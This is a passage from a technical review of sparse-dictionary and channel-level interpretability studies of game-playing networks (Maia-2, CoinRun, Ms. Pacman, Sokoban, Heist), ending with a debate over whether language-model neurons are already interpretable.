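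Monroe and colleagues took more care than most to avoid picking only good examples. They published the most activating positions for the first 20 features of each layer. The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so this is close to a random sample, and readers can use it to judge how many features are interpretable. But the study reports no precision or recall for its feature names and no interventions, and the researchers call their interpretability results preliminary.

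#### Making a weak player stronger

*Playing Dumb* used a dictionary to change the moves of Maia-2, an earlier network with 11 skill settings, from beginner to strong amateur. The study examined whether Maia-2 stops representing important facts about the position at the beginner setting, or still represents them but doesn't act on them.

Probes pointed to the second explanation. Across 172 chess concepts, such as an undefended piece on a particular square, the probes averaged about 96% accuracy, which hardly changed with skill level. The researchers then tried to make the low-skill network act on these concepts by strengthening features from a dictionary of 16,384.

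The researchers used human labels at two stages. First, they used 93 concepts to guide their choice of dictionary, 29 about the state of the board and 64 about the location of pieces. They then used the separate list of 172 concepts to find features to steer. For each concept, they ranked the features by how well their strength separated positions with the concept from positions without it. They tried multiplying the strengths of the best 1 to 20 features by factors between 2 and 20, and chose the combination that worked best on training positions. The experiment therefore tests only features that match known concepts.

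Steering was tested on positions where Maia-2 blundered at the lowest skill level and found the best move at the highest. Across the 71 concepts with enough positions, steering raised the share of best moves in the lowest skill band from 14.4% to 42.7%. Steering randomly chosen features raised it only to 16.3%. The probes were about as accurate after steering as before, so the improvement did not come from adding missing information about the concepts.

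Retraining only the network's output layer raised the same figure to 82.8%. The activations at the lowest skill level therefore contained most of the information needed to find the best move, and steering recovered about 40% of the possible gain. The retrained layer had the advantage of training on examples of the best moves, while steering changed none of Maia-2's weights.

The comparison with random features is less convincing than it appears, because the random interventions may have barely disturbed the network. Steering multiplies a feature's existing strength, and a randomly chosen feature in a sparse dictionary is likely to be inactive on most positions, where multiplying it by 20 leaves it at zero. A stricter control would choose at random among features that are active on the position and adjust the change to be equally large.

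The choice of positions also matters, because the researchers kept only those in which the best move deals with the concept, for example by defending a threatened piece or capturing an undefended one. Of the 172 concepts, 128 describe such threats on individual squares. Steering that only drew the network's move towards the relevant square would often produce the best move in these positions, but might produce a bad one elsewhere. The results therefore do not show that steering makes Maia-2 a better player in general, but they do support a link between the features and the concepts, because the share of moves that failed to deal with the concept fell from 93.7% to 48.6%, compared with 83.8% for random features.

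These features are also harder to interpret than those in MAIA-3 or BT4. Maia-2's transformer does not keep a separate list of numbers for each square, and the researchers averaged its eight lists into one before fitting the dictionary. A feature can therefore be active for a whole position but not for a particular square. Because Maia-2 can already find the best move in every test position when set to a high skill level, steering only had to restore an ability that a lower setting had suppressed. Leela has no such setting, so the experiment gives little reason to expect that strengthening tactical features would improve an engine that already plays at full strength.

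## What do dictionaries find in agents that play video games?

An agent that plays a video game usually receives only an image and has to work out from the pixels where the walls, enemies and rewards are, whereas a chess network receives a board with the pieces already labelled. Splitting the agent's activations into parts can therefore show which objects it recognises as well as how it responds to them. Researchers have done this mainly with two collections of games.

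The older collection contains Atari 2600 games, which have fixed scenes. Every game of Ms. Pacman starts in the same maze, and in the version DuPlessie used, the ghosts' movements depend only on the player's earlier moves. The newer collection, Procgen, has 16 games in which a program generates new levels, so the agent keeps seeing familiar objects in new places.

This difference affects how far one can trust a feature's name. Suppose a feature is active when Ms. Pacman picks up the power-up in the bottom-right corner. It might represent the power-up, the corner, or how that part of the screen looks, and in a fixed maze these nearly always occur together. Zhang, Lieffers and Pvarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, raise this problem with earlier studies of Atari agents. Those studies found that similar game states produced similar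 activations, but could not establish whether the states were similar in meaning or only in their pixels.

### Objects in CoinRun

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the founding study in this area, predates sparse autoencoders for language models by several years. It examined an agent that plays CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps from left to right past buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. The study used the original CoinRun, which differs slightly from the Procgen version but also generates its levels. The agent has no memory and sees one 64 by 64 pixel image at a time, with its current speed drawn in the top left corner. Because the coin is the only reward, the agent's value estimate is roughly the probability of completing the level, discounted for time.

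The researchers wanted to know which objects raised or lowered this estimate. They used a form of attribution called integrated gradients, which divides an output among the numbers in a hidden layer. If V is the value estimate and a is the layer's activation, the attribution of the number a_i is:

a_i × (average of ∂V/∂a_i as the activation grows from 0 to a)

The derivative measures how much V changes when a_i changes slightly. Averaging it along the whole path helps because the network may be sensitive to a number while that number is small and stop responding once it is large. The attributions add up to the value estimate with the real activation minus the estimate with every number in the layer set to zero.

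Hilton and colleagues then separated these attributions into positive and negative ones and applied NMF to them. This favours patterns that change the value estimate, whereas applying NMF directly to activations finds patterns that the layer responds to, whether or not they affect the output. With only four parts, the method found buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and a single part for either the agent or an enemy moving right. Most parts were close to single channels, so NMF was largely selecting the channels that mattered to the value estimate.

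The right name for a part sometimes depended on where in the image it was active. The coin part also responded to the speed display in the top left corner when the agent was running right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the image, so the network could use one direction for both without confusing them. Someone who looked only at the examples where the part was most active might miss the second use.

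#### Failures and false alarms

The agent failed about one level in 200. The researchers could usually explain why by following the attributions frame by frame. In one case, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw and hid it. The agent, which had no memory of the buzzsaw, drifted too far right in mid-air and could not avoid it when it reappeared. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, stepped off a box and landed on an enemy.

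The attributions also revealed cases where the network detected objects that were not there. It misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin, which raised the value estimate from 95% to 98% for one frame. In another frame, it misidentified the crouching agent as a buzzsaw, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour. The researchers selected these examples by hand, so the examples illustrate what the method can uncover but don't measure how often its explanations are right.

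#### Making the agent blind to an object

The editing experiment is a better test of the names. For a part with direction v, Hilton and colleagues changed the next layer's weights so that the activation's component along v no longer affected that layer's output. If v represents buzzsaws, the edited agent should run into more buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by cause.

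| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw part removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy part removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw part made failures at buzzsaws 34 times as common and left other failures almost unchanged. This is strong evidence that the name fits, because the edit's effect on the agent's play matched the name over thousands of levels. The enemy edit was less precise. Failures caused by right-moving enemies rose eightfold, perhaps because enemies can turn round.

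The last row shows that the original agent failed 32.20% of levels when it could not see buzzsaws at all. The edit therefore produced only about two-fifths of the possible increase in failures. Repeating the procedure brought this to about half before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the buzzsaw part does not include. A feature can therefore be named correctly without containing all the network's information about the object.

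### Do interpretable features need varied levels?

All these results came from the third of the network's five convolutional layers, because the others were much harder to interpret. Hilton and colleagues noticed that this layer mainly located objects, and that CoinRun randomised the positions of objects. The game's few visual patterns and its simple rules stay the same from level to level. They therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, that a network will usually develop interpretable features at a given level of description, such as objects, if and only if its training is varied enough at that level.

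The reasoning behind the "only if" part is that an agent trained on a few levels can memorise them, so it gains nothing from a general detector for coins or enemies. The "if" part is weaker, because the researchers did not expect variety to produce features the task does not need.

To test the hypothesis, they chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged eight features per agent without being told how many levels the agent had trained on. The table shows averages over the two agents, and interpretability is also averaged over the two researchers.

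| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is large, but individual judgements are noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher's score was 52.5% and the other's was 8.75%. The researchers could also partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on, because the value estimate rises more smoothly when an agent has memorised the time left in a level. They stopped judging once the trend seemed clear, which may have exaggerated it.

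The scoring also favours agents that generalise. The judges asked whether each feature focused consistently on the same objects, and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. They treated background objects, for example, as irrelevant. But an agent that has memorised 100 levels may use the background to recognise where it is. A feature that clearly and consistently picked out part of the background would get a low score, even if the agent relied on it. The experiment shows that variety leads agents to use the objects a person would use, but it is weaker evidence that features are hard to understand without variety.

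The researchers tried to increase variety at a lower level by retraining the agent with randomly generated artwork, with little success. When they searched for input images that would strongly activate the agent's features, they again found only clouds of colour. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

### Sparse autoencoders on Ms. Pacman

DuPlessie's studies of Ms. Pacman appear to be the only published work that fits sparse autoencoders to an Atari agent. The agent is a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward from each possible action and takes the one with the highest estimate. The network is small, with fewer than 880,000 weights, and chooses a move on every fifth frame, using only the current image.

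The first study, DuPlessie's *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, fitted a dictionary to a single agent that averaged 2,227 points. The later study of dead feature counts covered 24 agents with average scores from 358 to 2,411. Both used TopK autoencoders with 2,048 features, 50 of them active at a time.

The effects of features are easy to calculate because the dictionary covers the second-to-last layer, which is one linear step from the action estimates. Each unit of a feature's strength therefore adds a fixed amount to each of the nine estimates, whatever else is active. DuPlessie named features by comparing these amounts with the frames on which each feature was most active.

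| Feature | Frames on which it is active | Typical situation | Effect on the action estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 1.05% | Moving left along the bottom of the maze | Favours going up or straight on over turning back |
| 1410 | 2.39% | Losing the last life, anywhere in the maze | Favours up and right |
| 748 | 7.97% | Leaving the bottom-right corner with a power-up | Favours up and left over down and right |
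| 63 | 0.56% | Heading for the top-right power-up, or near a ghost that can be eaten | Favours right, and also up in the first case |

Features 55 and 748 are tied to particular places, as one would expect if the agent learned routes through a fixed maze. Their effects make sense in those places, but because the maze never changes, it is hard to tell whether feature 748 concerns power-ups or corners. Moving the power-up would help distinguish the two.

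Feature 1410 is the most surprising, because the game ignores the joystick once the last life is lost. DuPlessie concludes that the agent learned the concept of losing its last life even though this brought no benefit in training. However, a DQN learns by predicting future reward, which is zero for every action at this point, so recognising a lost game reduces the prediction error even if it cannot improve the score. The death animation is also visually distinctive, so the feature may only detect that animation.

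DuPlessie inspected several features of moderate frequency by hand and found most interpretable, but a large minority not. Neither study reports how well an agent plays when the reconstruction replaces its activations, or how its play changes when a feature is removed. The calculated effects show which actions a feature favours, but other features may outweigh it. The newer *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* uses a stricter check for its shape-sorting agents, whose task is not from Atari or Procgen. It counts only features that reach a required precision, and measures what share of the decisions involving a concept, such as choosing a certain bucket, those features cover. For Procgen's maze and Heist games, as for Sokoban, the main issue is whether a dictionary shows anything that the network's own channels don't.

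### Is there a true number of features?

In DuPlessie's 24 dictionaries, about 70% to 85% of the features were dead. Seventeen of the dictionaries had fewer than 512 live features, which is fewer than the layer has neurons, although the method is meant to find more features than dimensions. Dead features also make the remaining ones less sparse. If 80% are dead, about 410 are left, and since 50 must be active on every frame, the average live feature is active on 12% of frames. DuPlessie considers features active on more than about 10% of frames unlikely to be interpretable.

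DuPlessie proposes that the dead features may be unnecessary. Agents whose dictionaries had very few or very many live features tended to score badly, while the best agents had a moderate number. In *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*, a talk on the same experiments, DuPlessie (2025) put this number at 400 to 550 and suggested that it might be the "true" or "optimal" number for the game and network size.

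The statistical evidence for this is modest. A curve relating average score to the number of live features, fitted to the 24 agents, explains 33% of the variation in their scores, or 27% after adjusting for the number of terms in the curve, with a p-value of 0.015. This fit does not directly test the claim that the number of live features varies less among good agents. Each agent also had only one dictionary, so the results don't show how much the count would change if an agent's dictionary were retrained from a different random start.

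#### Dead features as a training problem

A more ordinary explanation is that DuPlessie's training may not have included measures to prevent dead features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found up to 90% dead features in dictionaries for language models when they took no such measures. They then set the encoder's initial weights to match the decoder's and added an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to reconstruct whatever the live ones miss. With both changes, only 7% of the features were dead in a dictionary of 16 million. DuPlessie's account of the training mentions neither.

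A count of live features can also change with the size of the dictionary. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, made a dictionary for a language model three times as large while keeping the number of active features the same. The dead share rose from 77.4% to 89.4%, so the number of live features grew by about 40%. If the number depended only on the underlying network, it should have stayed the same. DuPlessie tried several settings but reports counts for only one dictionary size and one value of K.

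Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, explain why the same settings can work for one network and fail for another. Identical autoencoders had almost no dead features on the language model GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. The cause lay in the average activation, μ. Before the activation function, a feature with encoder weights w has the strength:

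w · h = w · μ + w · (h − μ)

The first term on the right is the same for every input, while the second changes with the input. If μ is large, the first term dominates. Features pointing away from μ are then never active, and a few pointing towards it win the TopK competition every time. The researchers measure the problem by γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the list of standard deviations. For a TopK autoencoder, they derive the approximate share of features that are dead before training begins:

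dead share ≈ Φ(t − C/γ)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x, t depends on the fraction of features allowed to be active, and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 samples. DuPlessie's settings, 50 active features out of 2,048, give t ≈ 1.97. At the start of training, 71% of features would then be dead with a γ of 3, and 85% with a γ of 4.5. DuPlessie observed almost exactly this range after training. The match may be a coincidence, because training revives many features at these moderate values of γ, and DuPlessie reports neither γ nor the number of training steps. But ReLU makes every number in the agent's layer zero or positive, so the average activation cannot be zero unless the whole layer always outputs zero.

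Subtracting the average before training largely solves this problem. For AlphaFold3, it cut the initial share of dead features from 98% to under 5%. DuPlessie's autoencoders subtract a learned bias, which can gradually match the average, but Simon and colleagues found that this happens slowly when γ is high.

Feature 63 also suggests that the dead features were stuck rather than unnecessary. DuPlessie thinks it combines two concepts, and is puzzled that the autoencoder did not use one of its many dead features to separate them. But a dead feature receives no training signal from the reconstruction loss, so it cannot take over one of the concepts even if that would improve the reconstruction.

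An auxiliary loss does not always prevent dead features. On synthetic data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found more dead features in its sparsest BatchTopK dictionaries even with such a loss. Most of these features were occasionally active, but too rarely to count as live. In a weather model, *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) found that sparser dictionaries needed much more training to revive their dead features, and some never fully recovered. The number of dead features can thus depend on training length and the definition of "dead", as well as on the network.

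#### What differs between the agents

All 24 dictionaries used the same training settings, so the settings alone cannot explain why the count was related to the agents' scores. Unless the relation arose by chance, the agents' activations must have differed in some way, though not necessarily in the number of concepts they represented. A layer whose activations vary in only a few directions also produces dead features, because only features along those directions can win the competition. In one DNA model that Simon and colleagues examined, 4 of 4,096 directions held 99% of the variance, and about 58% of features stayed dead even after centring and training.

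DQNs may have a similar limitation. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that the share of dormant, or nearly inactive, neurons in DQNs rises steadily as the networks learn Atari games. A layer with many dormant neurons gives the dictionary less to describe. This is unlikely to explain the scores too, because *Uncovering RL Integration in SSL Loss* (2024) compared several Atari agents and found that neither their dormant neurons nor the number of independent directions in their layers accounted for differences in performance.

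Some evidence supports the idea that simple games need few features. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied agents whose image-processing layers kept their random initial weights. In the next layer, Breakout agents had only 17 to 26 active neurons, and some Pong agents had one or two. However, those numbers are far below 400 and come from different games and an unusual design. To show that Ms. Pacman has a true number of features, DuPlessie would need to subtract the average, revive dead features, and get about the same count when the dictionary's size, K and random start change.

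### Grouping states during training

To interpret Procgen agents, Zhang and colleagues added a module that sorts game states into eight clusters while the agent learns. One part of the module compresses each activation to a point on a two-dimensional map, with the aim of keeping similar states close together. Another part assigns the point to the nearest of eight cluster centres. The agent's policy then receives the cluster's number along with the original activation. The modified agents scored about as well as ordinary ones.

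An SAE describes a frame as a combination of many features, whereas this method gives it a single label. The labels tend to describe what the agent is doing. In Ninja, a game of jumping between ledges, one cluster contains frames where the agent walks along a ledge before jumping to a higher one, and another contains frames where it moves to the right edge to touch a mushroom. The labels make it easy to divide a recording into stages, but they cannot show which objects the agent recognises within a stage unless researchers change the image.

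In Jumper, the player searches for a carrot with the help of a radar. One cluster seemed to mean "touching the carrot below", although some of its frames contained no carrot. When the researchers erased the carrot from a frame that had one, the frame stayed in the same cluster, so the assignment apparently depended on the radar. Similarly, the mushroom cluster in Ninja seemed to depend on the wall at the right edge. In one episode without a visible mushroom, the agent paced on a ledge there for a long time and stayed in that cluster. These are single examples, but they show how a reasonable name can refer to the wrong object.

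Fifteen people also rated the clusters, with ten ratings for each of three games. On average, they agreed that the clips in a cluster showed the same skill, matched its description and helped to explain the agent, with mean scores from 4.1 to 4.5 out of 5. They saw no randomly formed clusters for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this agreement came from being given a plausible description.

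Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents naturally group states by meaning, but their own comparison casts doubt on this. When they plotted an ordinary agent's activations, they did not find clear clusters. Their module's training objective also rewards tighter clusters and changes the agent's activations, so the clusters are evidence about the modified agent. An SAE fitted afterwards would leave the agent unchanged. The researchers also did not change the cluster label by hand to see whether the agent's moves changed, so the policy may receive the label but make little use of it.

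## Do dictionaries show more than the network's own channels and neurons?

A sparse dictionary is worth fitting only if it reveals something that the layer's individual channels and neurons don't. If a single channel already tracks an object, a dictionary feature for the same object adds computation and error but no new information. In CoinRun, most of the parts that NMF found were close to single channels. Agents that play a maze game, Sokoban and Heist allow a closer comparison, because researchers have examined their channels directly.

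### Channels that track the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined an agent that plays Procgen's maze game, where the player looks for a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in a 5-by-5 area in the top right corner. When it was later placed elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers wanted to know how the network represents the cheese's location.

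They did this without a dictionary. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map. They compared these maps across mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels whose high values moved with the cheese.

To test this reading, the researchers replaced the values in the 11 channels with values from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. They checked the agent's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. Across 200 mazes, this move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they matched. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly through the cheese's location, but they also carry something else.

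Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to 5.5, in a single cheese channel, often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. Mini and colleagues measured the average probability (a geometric mean) of each move on the direct path to the chosen square. Over all squares of 13-by-13 mazes, it was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track it.

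Researchers can thus correctly identify channels by visual inspection and still miss part of the mechanism. A dictionary might have revealed the rest, but Mini and colleagues did not fit one. Their study shows that researchers can sometimes find and edit a representation of a goal without a dictionary.

### The same features in Sokoban, with lower scores

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* names seven features from TopK autoencoders for the agent's last layer. Three concern targets and boxes, and four concern the agent's next move. Every interpretable feature found in the autoencoders already existed in a single channel of the network. The table compares F1 scores for six of the seven named features.

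| Concept | Single channel | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|
| Target square | 97.8% | 98.0% |
| Unsolved target or box | 92.8% | 90.7% |
| Solved target | 93.0% | 91.6% |
| Next move is down | 88.7% | 87.6% |
| Next move is left | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| Next move is right | 91.7% | 85.8% |

Across the four moves, the SAE features scored 5.9 percentage points lower than the channels on average. The largest gap in the table comes from recall. The SAE feature for "left" has a recall of 63.2%, against 84.6% for the channel. The TopK rule may be partly responsible, because with K set to 8 it drops the feature wherever eight others are stronger. The feature's precision is higher than the channel's, at 96.1% against 85.5%, so it is the better detector for someone who mainly wants to avoid false alarms.

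The dictionary also separated two concepts that share a channel. Channel 7 is positive for unsolved targets and boxes and negative for solved targets. SAE features cannot be negative, so the dictionary uses a separate feature for each concept. Someone who looked only at the channel's highest values would miss the solved targets. However, using both its positive and negative values, the channel scores slightly better than the features on both concepts.

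The dictionaries may still have contained something new, since the researchers picked out interpretable features by eye from as many as 2,048 and could have missed some. However, probes that combined all the channels did little better than single channels. The scores were within half a point of each other for "left" and "right", and the probe scored about three points higher for "down". For these concepts, at least, little information was spread across channels for a dictionary to combine.

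#### Reading the plan from the weights

Some of the same researchers later went much further with channels alone. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they inspected all 96 channels in the network's three main layers and labelled 75. They classified 59 as path channels, which store where the agent or a box will go. To test this, they erased what these channels carried over from the previous step but let the network recompute them from the current board, and the solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels caused a drop of 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

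Editing the channels also changed the agent's moves more reliably than editing along the directions found by probes. Edits to box-movement channels produced an intended alternative move in 86.3% of cases, versus 82.5% for the probe. For channels that track the agent's own path, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers attribute this to the probe also giving weight to channels that correlate with the plan but do not affect it.

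Another advantage of channels is that the network's own weights connect them. The researchers could see that certain weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Where a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps. Other weights make competing directions at the same square suppress each other. The researchers found these mechanisms in four other training runs. Making the path-extending weights 1.4 times as large let an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level.

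Tracing such a mechanism between SAE features would be less direct, because each connection runs through a decoder, the network's own weights and another encoder. It would also miss any part of the mechanism that the SAEs fail to reconstruct. A dictionary could still help with the 21 of 96 channels that have no label, but the earlier autoencoders found no interpretable feature that the channels lacked.

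### Shared channels in Heist

In Procgen's Heist game, the agent collects up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red), opens the matching locks and then takes a gem. Researchers trained an agent with five convolutional layers on unlimited generated levels. They wanted to know whether it has a separate channel for each of its four targets, like the cheese channels in the maze agent.

They recorded the agent walking through a T-shaped maze and, at each step, swapped the item at the end of one arm without changing anything else. The same channels were active for all four items, but at different average levels. In two of the later layers, conv3a and conv4a, a channel's average rose and fell over the run in nearly the same way for all four items (mean correlations of 0.96 and 0.93), so changing the item mainly shifted the average up or down.

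#### Shifting a whole layer

If the level of activation marks the target, shifting it should change which item the agent pursues. The researchers tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks, where the agent could take any item first. Without any shift, the agent took the blue key first in 93% of runs. When they added 4.8 to every activation in conv4a, it took the green key first in 94%. When they subtracted 5.8, it took the red key first in 52%.

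The researchers explain this through negative activations, which mark areas the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an item, the activations around it rise towards zero. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Adding a constant therefore makes the layer's activations resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next.

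This explanation fits the green key but not the red one. The red key comes last, so reaching it should have required a larger increase, but in conv4a it required a decrease, and the researchers are unsure why. In an earlier layer, conv2a, adding 0.3 made the agent take the red key first in 75% of runs. The best result for the gem, 50%, came from the first layer. A constant shift is an effective way to redirect the agent, but researchers cannot yet predict which item a given shift will select.

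#### Setting regions to zero

In a more careful experiment, the researchers set the activations to zero only in three of the four arms of the maze, and in every test the agent went to the remaining arm. The other three arms were still open, and zero is within the normal range of these activations. Thirteen of the layer's 32 channels were enough to produce the effect.

This is good evidence that the negative values mark places to visit. It is weaker evidence about how the network distinguishes the keys, because the agent avoided the zeroed arms regardless of which items were there, even after the researchers had shuffled the items among them.

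#### What the autoencoders added

The shared channels might have reflected superposition. To check, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many features as channels and five training runs per layer. If the network had a separate direction for each item, the dictionary should have contained it. The agent's performance was 99.6% of the original when reconstructions replaced the activations in conv4a, and 102% when they did so in conv3a, presumably above 100% by chance.

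Single features, like single channels, were active for several items at different levels. By fixing a feature's strength at one place in a maze, the researchers could redirect the agent towards different items, depending on the strength they chose. However, most of the successful edits to channels and features needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. These edits show how later layers respond to extreme inputs, which may not be how the agent normally chooses a target. The experiment with zeroed regions avoids this problem.

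The high fidelity shows that the autoencoders kept the information the agent needs, but not that they separated it correctly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four SAE designs on synthetic data with known features. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. On real activations, dictionaries with partly random features scored about as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing.

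Perfect reconstruction is especially uninformative in a layer as narrow as Heist's. A dictionary can reconstruct 32 channels exactly with 64 features, one for the positive values of each channel and one for the negative values. Its features would show every pattern in the channels because they would just be the channels split by sign. The sparsity penalty discourages this solution, but a weak penalty might allow something close to it. The Heist result would be stronger if the pattern also appeared in dictionaries with far fewer active features.

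### When the strength carries the meaning

Even a well-trained dictionary may not separate concepts that differ only in strength. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activation along one direction v is −12 while the agent heads for the blue key, −8 for the green key, −4 for the red key and 0 for the gem. One feature pointing along −v can reproduce all four values with strengths of 12, 8, 4 and 0. Separate features for the three keys would all have to point the same way, so they would not reproduce the activation more accurately. They would not reduce the sparsity penalty either, since a strength of 8 adds the same penalty in a "green" feature as in the shared one. Separating the keys therefore would not lower the training loss, however large the dictionary is.

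The information is still there, but the feature is easy to misname. Its strongest activations would all involve the blue key, so researchers might call it a blue-key feature and dismiss the weaker activations as noise. If they then counted it as active above 10% of its maximum, it would also be active for the green and red keys. With all three keys equally common, its precision as a blue-key detector would be only a third. Plotting its strength for each target would reveal the pattern.

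A linear probe on conv3a identified the Heist agent's current target with 99.3% accuracy, but this doesn't show that each target has its own direction. If the probe can add a constant to each target's score, it can also distinguish targets encoded as different levels along a single direction. The first layer provides some evidence for separate detectors, since several individual channels there identified the blue key, the red key or the gem with more than 90% accuracy. The researchers did not report autoencoders for that layer, so their dictionaries cannot show how the network combines these detectors later.

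Changes over time are also easy to miss. The Heist researchers noticed the role of negative activations by plotting channel averages over whole episodes, which jumped whenever the agent collected an item. Ordinary SAE training doesn't use the order of frames, so it doesn't favor features that describe such jumps. Researchers could plot SAE features the same way, but they won't see the pattern if they look only at the most activating frames.

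In another example, the Sokoban agent sometimes has to push two boxes across the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second push until the first has happened, and a short-term channel then takes over. On a single board, both channels seem to mean "push a box this way", and researchers can tell them apart only by comparing them over several steps.

### Narrow layers and wide ones

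These three agents may be unusually easy to interpret without a dictionary. Their layers are narrow, but their games also contain few kinds of object. Because each channel is a spatial map, the network doesn't need a separate direction for each possible position of the cheese. It may therefore have little need for superposition, in which case a dictionary would have few overlapping features to separate.

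The design of a layer also matters. An activation function usually acts on each channel separately, which favors keeping a concept in one channel over spreading it across several. The first two layers of the Sokoban network have no activation function between them, so their individual channels have no special status. To interpret these layers, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* combined their weights with those of the next layer into a single step.

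Unlike in the puzzle agents, the dictionary did better in the chess transformer BT4, where Lin and colleagues found that transcoder features were rated far more consistent than neurons. BT4 is wider, with 1,024 numbers per square, but it also differs from the puzzle agents in its game and design. A better test of whether width explains the difference would be to train the same kind of agent at several widths and compare its channels with a dictionary at each one.

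### The case for neurons in language models

In late 2026, research on other kinds of network added support to the argument for studying a network's own parts. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition had been the wrong explanation for neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts. A neuron here is a single value in an MLP after the activation function, or a channel in an image model.

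One of Cammarata's examples is InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret. After changes to the network's design, but not to its size or training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and they remained readable. In the smaller ones, a neuron might respond to many kinds of car, but it didn't combine cars with something unrelated. This is evidence against the idea that networks mix unrelated concepts whenever they run out of space, because the smallest versions should then have been the hardest to read.

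Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, so channel 7 in the Sokoban network would count as two poles, one for unsolved squares and one for solved ones. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentage depends on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single function.

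*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, tested some of these ideas on another language model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero in the parts of the model that process only selected words raised its prediction loss by just 2.9%. A judge model given a written description of a neuron could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. However, some neurons combined unrelated functions.

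In November, Anthropic published a different argument for neurons, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looks at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

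Cammarata's evidence comes from image and language models, and the other two studies used only language models, so none of them establishes that a game-playing agent's neurons are readable. Shone and Dunlap's approach does suggest another way to interpret the Heist channels. A channel that is active for every key and the gem seems to mix four concepts if one looks only at its inputs, but it may have a single function if it always draws the agent towards a place. Testing this would require measuring the channel's effect on the agent's moves for each item separately, at normal activation levels.

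Readable neurons may also be less useful for some tasks than methods trained for the purpose. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons steered language models about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Even if most neurons have a clear meaning, a model may use too many of them at once for a person to follow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Cammarata and Tigges, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need for each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The Sokoban agent has 96 channels in its main layers, few enough for researchers to inspect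 every one. For an agent the size of a large language model, a dictionary might still be worth using despite its errors if it described each decision with far fewer parts.

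## What do dictionaries find in robot and driving policies?

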